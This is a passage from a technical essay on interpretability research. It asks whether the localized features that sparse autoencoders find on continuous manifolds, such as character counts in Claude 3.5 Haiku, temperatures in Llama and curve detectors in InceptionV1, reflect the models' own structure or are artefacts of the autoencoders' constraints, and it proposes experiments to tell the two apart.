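The most detailed study of such a curve is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published online by Anthropic in October 2025). It examines how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. The model receives tokens, not characters, so it must compute how many characters the current line already contains and whether the next word will fit. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

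A linear probe, which predicts the count from a weighted sum of the activations, had an R² of 0.985 after one of the model's first layers. A set of 150 logistic probes, each trained to recognize a single count, had a typical error of 5 characters. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the linear probe's R² would also correspond to an error of about 5 characters.

Both kinds of probe read the same activations, but the linear probe's output rises steadily with the count, while each logistic probe's output has a peak. The peaks come from the training labels, since each logistic probe was trained to respond to one count and not to the others, so they are not evidence that the model has a separate unit or direction for each range of counts.

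Averaged activations reflect the model's own geometry more closely. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream over all tokens with the same count, which gave 150 vectors. Six principal components captured 95% of the variance, and in this six-dimensional space the vectors formed a twisting curve with neighbouring counts close together.

Two interventions tested whether the model uses this curve. Removing the subspace that contains it made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. In the other experiment, they replaced the average vector for the true count with the average for a different one:

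a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

Here a is the activation in a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, and μ_c is the average activation for a count of c. The experiment changed the activations of the last two tokens in three neighbouring layers. This affected whether the model predicted a line break, even when the change was restricted to the six dimensions.

These experiments are strong evidence that Haiku uses a curve to represent the count. None of them identifies separate bumps, because the results would be the same if we rotated the axes of the residual stream. So far, the clearest evidence that a model's own units divide a variable into bumps comes from rectified units, such as the curve detectors.

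Work on open models suggests that the details may not generalize. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* concludes that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) repeats part of the study on models including Llama 3.1 8B and reports a disagreement with Anthropic's findings.

### Why the curve is rippled

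Each logistic probe's response fell on either side of its own count, then rose slightly again further away, a pattern that was not built into the labels. The average activation vectors had the same pattern. Vectors for neighbouring counts were similar, those for counts further apart had negative similarities, and those for counts further apart still had positive ones. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing and attribute it to the small number of dimensions.

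Their simplified model uses points on a circle. Each point's vector should resemble those of its neighbours and be perpendicular to all the others, which is easy to achieve with one dimension per point. The similarity between two points depends only on the angle δ between them, so we can write it as a sum of cosines:

f(δ) = c₀ + c₁ cos δ + c₂ cos 2δ + …

The constant needs one dimension and each cosine needs two. With only five dimensions, the best approximation keeps the terms shown and drops the rest. If the intended peak is very narrow, c₁ and c₂ are both about twice c₀, which gives

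f(δ) = (1 + 2 cos δ + 2 cos 2δ) / 5

This starts at 1, reaches zero at 72°, falls to −0.25 at about 104° and rises to 0.2 at 180°. The dropped terms would have cancelled these ripples. The points form a curve in space that bends repeatedly, which keeps neighbours close together while separating points further along.

Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result from a simulation that didn't use the cosine formula. They placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, with each point attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve. In three dimensions, the curve looked like the seam of a baseball, a shape other researchers had found in language models' representations of colours, dates and years.

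The cosine account fits Haiku better than the simulation does in one respect. To compare the count with the line width, Haiku has to slide the curve along itself by a linear operation, which the cosine construction allows but the simulation's curves generally don't. The cosine fit isn't exact. Waves explain up to 10% less variance in Haiku's curve than the same number of principal components, probably because the curve represents larger counts less precisely.

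This explanation assumes only that similarity should be local and that dimensions are scarce, so it requires neither nonnegativity nor sparsity. It also gives a reason to doubt that the curve is a rotated place-cell code. In a population of nonnegative units with identical, evenly spaced bumps, similarity falls to zero with distance and stays there. Subtracting the average would make the distant similarities negative, but they still wouldn't rise again.

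Ripples may also explain the oscillatory neurons in OPT. Gurnee and colleagues note that the vectors GPT-2 learned for token positions form a rippled helix. If OPT's position vectors do too, a ReLU neuron that responds to them could be active once per turn of the helix. Such a neuron would lose its repeated fields if the model had no position vectors, as happened in the smallest OPT model.

### The sparse features for the same curve

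Gurnee and colleagues found the sparse features first. They had tried to understand the mechanism with probes alone but made little progress, partly because they didn't know which quantities to look for. The features came from a ten-million-feature crosscoder, a relative of the SAE trained on several layers at once. Like an SAE, it has a nonnegative code and sparsity pressure.

Ten of its features had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the character count. Each was active over one range, such as 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges overlapped so that most counts activated two or three features. Together, the ten features reconstructed the average curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. Ten is fairly close to the minimum of seven features that a nonnegative code needs for a curve that is centred on zero and spans six dimensions.

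The features are good evidence that a sparse code can describe the curve well, but not that the model divides it into ten parts. The crosscoder's constraints favour bumps, and choosing features with smooth profiles may have favoured them further. The widening of the bumps at higher counts probably comes from the model, because the responses of the logistic probes also widen, and the probes had no sparsity pressure and a separate label for every count.

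Crosscoders of three different sizes learned features with very similar ranges. Gurnee and colleagues therefore call this division of the curve canonical, and suggest that the start of the line anchors it, whereas a circle has no such anchor. The similarity is also evidence that, at least for this curve, larger dictionaries don't keep dividing the same manifold more finely. But all three crosscoders had the same kinds of constraint, so the similar ranges could come from those constraints and not from the model.

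Larger dictionaries sometimes split features in another way. Three features were all active between about 20 and 45 characters, but one responded at every line width, one responded most strongly on long lines, and one responded most strongly when the count was close to the end of the line. These features depend on a second variable as well as the count, so a single tuning curve doesn't fully describe them.

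### Attention heads that tile the end of the line

Haiku's attention heads have localized responses that don't depend on the crosscoder. An attention head takes the dot product of the current token's query vector with each earlier token's key vector, then converts these dot products into nonnegative weights that add up to 1. In some heads, the query depends on the current character count, and the key from the previous line break depends on the line width.

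In the residual stream, the directions for character count and line width are only weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The attention head's weights rotate the two curves so that each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends most strongly to the previous line break when a certain number of characters remain.

Gurnee and colleagues found several of these heads in the same layer, each with its peak at a different distance from the end of the line. Their responses overlapped and together covered the last part of the line. One head isn't enough to determine the distance because its response is similar on both sides of its peak. One head, for example, gave similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left.

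They also measured the size of each head's output, which has a peak too, but a size can't be negative no matter how the model encodes distance. The attention weights are better evidence of localized tuning because the model computes with them. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line in the residual stream. Added together, the outputs form a two-dimensional curve that separates all the distances, so a few overlapping, nonnegative responses here produce a continuous curve in a space where coordinates can be negative.

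## Tests of whether the localized features belong to the model or to the autoencoder

The claim that the model contains a continuous curve, such as the helix of years in Llama 3.1 8B, is separate from the claim that the model divides this curve into the ranges over which SAE features are active. The evidence for the curves is good, because moving activations along them changed the outputs of both Llama and Claude 3.5 Haiku in predictable ways. But those experiments moved activations between averages and didn't use SAE features, so the results would have been the same wherever an SAE divided the curves.

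To test the second claim, we can keep the model fixed and change the SAE.

| Change to the SAE | If the divisions are the model's | If the divisions are the SAE's |
|---|---|---|
| More features | The ranges stay the same | The ranges get narrower until this no longer lowers the loss |
| Larger k | The ranges stay the same | The ranges widen and overlap more |
| Different architecture | The ranges stay the same | The edges move or become sharper or softer |
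| Different random seed | The ranges stay the same | The ranges shift, unless something in the data anchors them |
| Signed activities allowed | Each feature keeps its single positive bump | Features also respond negatively elsewhere on the curve |

These predictions can fail. An SAE can impose stable divisions on an undivided curve, because a curve with two ends, or with some values much more common than others, may have only one best tiling. Training can also miss divisions that exist in the model. So stable ranges are evidence that the features belong to the model only if an SAE would not have found equally stable ranges on an undivided curve.

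### The shapes each architecture allows

An SAE's encoder computes a weighted sum of the activations for each feature, then replaces the list of sums with the nearest code that its activation function permits. ReLU permits any nonnegative code, and TopK permits only those with at most k active features. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses this description to derive each feature's receptive field, the set of activation vectors that turn it on. In ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, a receptive field is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. In TopK SAEs, it is a union of pyramids, because a feature's rank depends mainly on the direction of the activation vector. Hindupur and colleagues also designed SpaDE, an SAE whose receptive fields depend on distance.

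Suppose a model represents temperature t along a straight line in activation space. Every weighted sum of the activations is then a linear function of t, so a ReLU feature can only respond to t with a ramp. With a TopK limit of one, a feature is active only where its sum is the largest, and for linear functions this is a single interval. A feature in the middle of the line is therefore active over a limited range. Its activation changes linearly within that range and switches on and off abruptly at the edges.

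SpaDE gives true bumps on the same line. Each feature has a learned point wᵢ, and the code is

z = sparsemax(−λ‖x − wᵢ‖²)

where sparsemax turns the list of scores into nonnegative activities that add up to 1, many of them exactly zero. If the points lie a distance s apart along the line and λ = 1/s², each tuning curve is a triangle that peaks at the feature's own point and reaches zero at its two neighbours. SpaDE's training penalty, Σ zᵢ‖x − wᵢ‖², then averages s²/6. Halving the spacing cuts the penalty to a quarter, so SpaDE gains from tiling a line that a single ReLU feature could reconstruct exactly.

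So a ramp, a clipped ramp and a bump can all come from identical activations. We therefore need to know the autoencoder's architecture before treating a tuning curve's shape as evidence about the model, though a bump isn't necessarily an artefact.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the limits of each architecture on clusters and classes rather than on a continuous variable. In one test, the data were clusters in a plane, some of which no straight line could separate from the rest. They scored each feature by F1, which is 1 if the feature is active for every point in a cluster and no other points. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a separable cluster and no more than 0.5 on an inseparable one, whereas SpaDE scored 1 on both. However, the SpaDE codes for one cluster fell into two groups, although the cluster itself was not divided.

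In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The other SAEs mostly avoided this problem by using more features for clusters with more dimensions. A TopK SAE may describe one manifold compactly and another poorly, even if the model treats both the same way.

The maps of Llama's circle of days match the predicted shapes, with angular sectors for TopK and straighter boundaries for L1. But Bhalla and colleagues also mapped points far from the circle, where the model's activations may never fall, and most of the visible difference between architectures is there. A straight boundary and the edge of a sector can cross the circle at the same place, so the maps don't show that the SAEs divide the circle itself differently.

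The maps' separate regions for each day are also weak evidence. The 420 prompts used for the circle paired times of day with the seven day names, so the activations already came in seven groups, and almost any method of grouping them would find seven regions.

### The same manifold in different SAEs

A more direct test is whether different SAEs learn the same features. Bhalla and colleagues matched the features of SAEs trained on the same layer of Llama using optimal transport, which minimizes the total distance between matched items. They compared the features' directions and their activities, both on random training data and on points from one manifold at a time.

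The directions matched weakly, and most weakly between SpaDE and the other designs. Activities on random data were slightly more consistent but didn't match clearly. Activities on a single manifold matched strongly. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the geometry of a manifold is consistent across SAEs but individual features are not.

The strong match is good evidence that the SAEs all represent the same curve, but only weak evidence that they divide it at the same places. Suppose two SAEs tile a variable with triangular bumps, each twice as wide as the spacing between peaks, and one tiling is shifted by half a spacing. The edges are then as misaligned as possible. Even so, each tuning curve has a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the nearest curve on either side in the other SAE, about 0.03 with the next ones out, and zero with the rest. An optimal-transport comparison would therefore find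 a fairly good match between the tilings even though none of their edges line up.

The weak match elsewhere is also only weak evidence against the localized features belonging to the model, because most features in a dictionary of 32,768 have nothing to do with days or temperatures, and some of the SAEs had twice as many features as others. A better test would be to record where neighbouring tuning curves cross in each SAE, and check whether the crossings agree across SAEs more closely than they would after a random shift along the curve.

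### Random seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with the same architecture and data, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two SAEs to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same partner in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

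Two TopK SAEs trained with different random seeds on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared only 42% of their 32,768 features. For SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in a given SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unmatched features still had clear meanings, so a single training run probably misses many interpretable features.

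The overlap between seeds fell as the number of features or k increased, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima of the training loss, and suggest that SAEs trained from different seeds may also represent the same nonlinear feature with different sets of linear directions.

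Bhalla and colleagues develop that suggestion, arguing that a manifold has many equally good tilings, so runs can differ without either being wrong. This is true of a circle, where rotating all the features together leaves the loss unchanged. But it probably explains little of the 42%, because such a rotation wouldn't show up at the 0.7 threshold. With n features spaced evenly around a circle, each is at most 180°/n from its nearest counterpart in another tiling. For four features this is 45°, which has a cosine of 0.71, so all of them would count as shared even if every edge had moved.

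The same problem affects curves that bend through more dimensions. For the five-dimensional rippled curve described earlier, six features pass the threshold at any shift, and with ten features the similarity never falls below 0.90. The low overlap between runs must come mostly from other causes, such as ordinary features that one run finds and another misses, or manifolds with too many dimensions for a few features to cover closely. For simple curves, a seed test would have to compare tuning curves, which Paulo and Belrose did not do.

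### How the sparsity objective affects reproducibility

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that massive activations are one cause of instability. These are extreme values that language models produce in a few entries of the residual stream at certain tokens. In the middle layers of ten models, they concentrated between 70% and 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage had no match in a second run of a TopK SAE.

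Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss in GPT-2 raised sharing among the top 50 features from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. In ordinary SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty, 95% to 100% of the top 50 features were shared in each of the eight models tested. With TopK, 10% or fewer were shared in five of the eight.

A single feature that points along the dominant direction can reconstruct it with an activity of 1. Two features that point 45° to either side can also reconstruct it, with activities of about 0.71 each, because their perpendicular parts cancel. If k is large enough for both features to be active, TopK does not favour either solution, and different seeds can end up with different ones. The L1 norm is 1 for the single feature and 1.41 for the pair, so an L1 penalty favours the single feature.

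The TopK objective also has no single best solution on a circle, where four features do as well as sixteen if two can be active at once. Whether two runs agree therefore depends partly on whether the objective has a single best solution, so high agreement between L1 SAEs is not good evidence that the model itself uses their features.

The explanation is also incomplete. In GPT-2, the L1 penalty did not leave one feature in charge of the dominant direction. The number of features partly aligned with it grew from 65 to 1,307, and these features became far more reproducible, with sharing up from 3% to 72%. Removing the dominant direction before training also made the most important features reproducible, but across whole dictionaries only 44–68% of features were shared. Massive activations therefore don't account for most of the instability that Paulo and Belrose found. (Although Delisle and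 Tan call the features that jointly rebuild the dominant direction "tiles", these do not divide up the range of a variable, and the experiments did not measure tuning curves.)

### Random networks and random features

If an SAE finds convincing features in a network that has learned nothing, features of that kind aren't good evidence that another network has learned something. For *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had a language model explain each sampled feature, then scored how well the explanation predicted which tokens activated the feature.

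The scores were similar for trained and random models in many settings, particularly for larger models. They were close to chance only in a control that replaced every token's input vector with fresh noise. But in trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, whereas in random models, features in every layer responded mostly to single tokens. The result therefore mostly shows a weakness in the scores, and doesn't establish that SAEs find the same things in both kinds of network.

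Single-token features can still produce tuning curves that look meaningful. Llama's periodic year features may respond only to the final digit's token. If attention carries forward information from a year's first token, such as 198 in 1987, a feature for that token is active for all years in the 1980s and no others. A network with random weights could produce both kinds of feature, so Llama's periodic features and some of its decade features may require very little learning. Smooth tuning that extends from one decade into the next is harder to explain this way, because we wouldn't expect the vectors for 197 and 198 to be similar without training.

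One of the random models in this study kept the trained token vectors and randomized everything else. Comparing it with a fully random model and the trained model, by plotting feature activity against the year for each, would separate the contributions of tokenization, token vectors and later layers.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the SAE and left the language models unchanged. One version kept the encoder at its random starting weights and learned only the thresholds and the decoder. Another froze the decoder, and a third kept each decoder direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. The researchers trained the SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B.

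The partly random SAEs came close to fully trained ones on all four standard measures:

| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted changes to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The version with limited movement is only partly random, because its directions can still change a lot during training. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37°, enough to reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to its starting one. A similarity of 0.6 is very high in a space with thousands of dimensions, where random directions are nearly perpendicular. This version's good scores are therefore less surprising than those of an SAE with a fully frozen part.

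The frozen encoder is the more useful control for localized tuning. If the model's activations contain a circle, a random encoder direction almost always gives a cosine, which a threshold at the right level turns into a bump. A random encoder can therefore turn such a circle into bumps with random preferred angles. In practice, many of its features would do this only if their thresholds, which have to suit all kinds of text, happened to fall in the right range.

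Neither study of random controls measured tuning to a continuous variable. Of the comparisons between SAEs described so far, only those by Bhalla and colleagues did. The others are evidence about how far to trust SAE features in general, and we can apply them to bumps only by inference.

### The gaps between curve detectors

InceptionV1 is a better starting point than Llama because some of its neurons are known to have localized tuning. The ten curve detectors in layer 3b leave gaps in the orientations they cover, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports SAE features that fill these gaps. The paper interprets these features as detectors that exist in the model but are not visible in single neurons.

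This could well be right. Suppose one neuron responds to a curve in the gap and to an unrelated pattern, while a second neuron responds to the same curve and to a different pattern. The two neurons are active together only when the curve is present. An SAE feature for that combination would be tuned to the gap alone, and the next layer could detect the same combination through its weights. Some neurons in layer 3b do have two preferred orientations, so the model has the kind of neurons this code would need.

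But sparsity could also lead an SAE to add features if the model had no such detectors. When a curve's orientation lies midway between the preferred orientations of two neighbouring neurons with overlapping bumps, both neurons are equally active. If this activity pattern is scaled to length 1, the SAE can represent it with two features that each copy one neuron and have activities of 0.71, or with one feature that learns the combination and has an activity of 1. The second option has a lower L1 norm and uses fewer features, so sparsity pressure favours a new curve feature between the existing ones whether or not the model treats that orientation separately.

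The part of the circle without gaps could help decide between these readings. If the SAE's features match the known neurons there and new features appear only in the gaps, the SAE is probably recovering detectors that no single neuron in the model implements. If new features also appear between neurons that already cover their range well, the SAE is probably adding its own divisions. Michaud and colleagues found near-duplicate directions in an SAE trained on this model, so the second outcome is a real possibility.

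The next layer's weights would be even better evidence. A detector that the model uses should have its own pattern of connections, for example to units that respond to circles or spirals containing curves of that orientation, while one that the SAE added would just have the average of its neighbours' connections.

### The case for the model's own features

The main theoretical reason to trust SAE features is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that models represent more features than they have dimensions by keeping only a few active at once. If activations are sums of a few nonnegative features, a sparse nonnegative code is the right way to find them.

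Korznikov and colleagues tested this best case with artificial data. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of features and sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other designs recovered almost none, even though they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others recovered between 7% and 9%. Building data from sparse features therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE will recover them, although the TopK result is a fair reason for optimism about some designs.

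The hypothesis also concerns sparsity between concepts, which doesn't imply that the parts of each concept are sparse. For example, temperature is a sparse concept if few texts mention it, but the model could still represent the temperatures that do appear as points on an undivided curve.

A second argument, based on causal effects, is weak evidence that a feature belongs to the model. Changing an SAE feature's activity often changes the model's output in the expected way, which would be surprising if the feature were only an artefact, but partly random SAEs did just as well as trained ones at making targeted changes. Changing activity along any direction that lies partly in the space of a curve will have some effect on an output that depends on the curve.

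Removing an SAE feature can also have a large effect because of how the SAE splits up the activation. When Delisle and Tan removed only the part of an important feature that lay outside the dominant direction, the average damage in four models was 88–100% of the damage from removing the whole feature. This fits their view that these parts of several features normally cancel out, and that removing one feature disrupts the cancellation. If so, the damage doesn't show that the model has a part matching the feature.

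Steering with a single feature is also a poor test on a curve because it can move the activation off the curve. For example, adding one unit in the 90° direction to a point at 0° on a circle of radius 1 gives a point at 45° with a length of 1.41, outside the circle. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such departures from the manifold explain why steering with single features often works badly. If so, neither success nor failure at steering is good evidence of whether a feature belongs to the model.

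The best argument that the localized features belong to the model comes from components that read the curve and can't have negative outputs. An attention weight or ReLU neuron that is active over one range of values divides the curve in a way that matters to the computation. Haiku's attention heads do this for the end of a line, and researchers can measure them without an SAE. But the argument works only if the heads' ranges match the features' ranges, and the heads divide up the number of characters remaining, while the crosscoder features mostly divide up the number already written. In Llama, the neurons that read the residual stream are gated and can have negative outputs, so it's less clear that they would divide a curve into ranges at all.

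### The case for imposition

Sparsity and nonnegativity are enough for an SAE to produce localized features from a plain circle, which has no divisions. This is the strongest reason to suspect that the features come from the SAE rather than the model. The SAE's objective also doesn't depend on how the model's own units are tuned, since rotating the activations and the SAE's weights together leaves it unchanged.

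Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove a related result about what sparsity keeps and discards. They model an activation as the sum of a fixed cue of strength a along one direction and random variation of strength b spread over many other directions, then find the code that minimizes squared error plus λ times its L1 norm. The cue's coefficient shrinks by only λ/2, but the penalty removes nearly all of the variation because it is spread over many small coefficients. With a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and 100 other directions, the code keeps 64% of the cue's squared length and at most about 5% of the variation's.

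Coefficients in this model can have either sign, so sparsity alone causes the loss, even though the available directions could reconstruct the activation perfectly. The theorem doesn't cover continuous variables, but a similar bias could affect them. If the token "Wednesday" always comes with a particular point on the circle of days, an SAE may encode the token and lose weaker information about how Wednesday relates to the other days.

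Ma and colleagues looked for features specific to reasoning and found that inserting a few associated tokens into ordinary text activated between 45% and 90% of the candidates. The same check would help with tuning curves. A feature that is really tuned to temperature should respond similarly to "forty degrees", "40°F" and a description of a chilly morning.

The best reply to the argument that the SAE imposes localized features is that real curves are less symmetrical than an idealized circle. Some values are more common than others, many variables have endpoints, and models represent some ranges more precisely. An SAE's divisions may follow these irregularities and so contain information about the model, even if the SAE created the divisions. The three crosscoders that divided Haiku's character count into similar ranges may be an example. But the SAE could still affect where the boundaries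 fall, so this reply supports the claim that the features describe the curve usefully more strongly than the claim that they are parts of the model.

### An experiment to separate the two

None of these studies fitted the same activations with and without each constraint and then checked the resulting divisions against the model's later layers. A suitable experiment would train four codes on the same activations, with the same number of features and about the same reconstruction error. The four would cover every combination of signed or nonnegative activities with either a sparsity penalty or an L2 penalty, which favours low total activity without favouring zeros.

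The table lists the expected results for the four codes in two extreme cases. In one, the model represents a variable as a plain circle. In the other, it uses a separate, perpendicular direction for each of ten non-overlapping ranges of the variable, and each code has ten features available.

| Code | Plain circle | Ten separate directions |
|---|---|---|
| Signed, dense | Cosines | Arbitrary mixtures of the ten ranges |
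| Nonnegative, dense | Bumps covering half the circle | One feature per range |
| Signed, sparse | A positive bump and a negative one opposite | One feature per range |
| Nonnegative, sparse | Narrow bumps | One feature per range |

The last row, an ordinary SAE, is the least informative of the four because it gives localized features in both cases. The two middle rows separate the cases clearly. Fel and colleagues came close to one of these comparisons with their signed blocks, but they changed the sign constraint and how features are selected at the same time.

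Real curves probably fall between the extremes, so the second half of the experiment would look for divisions in the model itself. Temperature in Llama is a good variable to start with. Bhalla and colleagues used prompts of the form "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside" and took the activation from the last token, which is the same at every temperature, so a feature that only detects the current token can't produce tuning to temperature.

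Their steering method already covers much of this test. It moves an activation through five to ten evenly spaced points between one average and the next, and records the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "burning". The test would also need to measure how much each small movement of equal length changes the activity of later neurons and the probabilities of the output words. If the model divides the curve, these changes should be concentrated at the edges of its ranges rather than spread more evenly.

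Researchers could then compare those edges with the SAE's edges, the points where one SAE feature gives way to the next. The comparison needs a baseline, such as the same set of SAE edges shifted along the curve by random amounts, because some SAE edges will fall near the model's edges by chance.

English also has a boundary between "chilly" and "warm", which the last layers might impose on a smooth curve. To help rule this out, researchers could ask the model to describe the temperature in words, convert it to Celsius and say whether a puddle would freeze. Edges that stay in the same place across these tasks would suggest divisions in the shared representation, while edges that move with the task would come from the later computation that uses the curve.

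Two controls would test whether the method works. The model's divisions are already known for InceptionV1's curve detectors, so the method should find them. To test a case where the model has no such divisions, researchers could add an artificial circle to a model's activations, in a plane that the later layers largely ignore, and train the SAE on the result. The SAE's features should tile the circle, but the boundaries between them should match nothing in the rest of the model.
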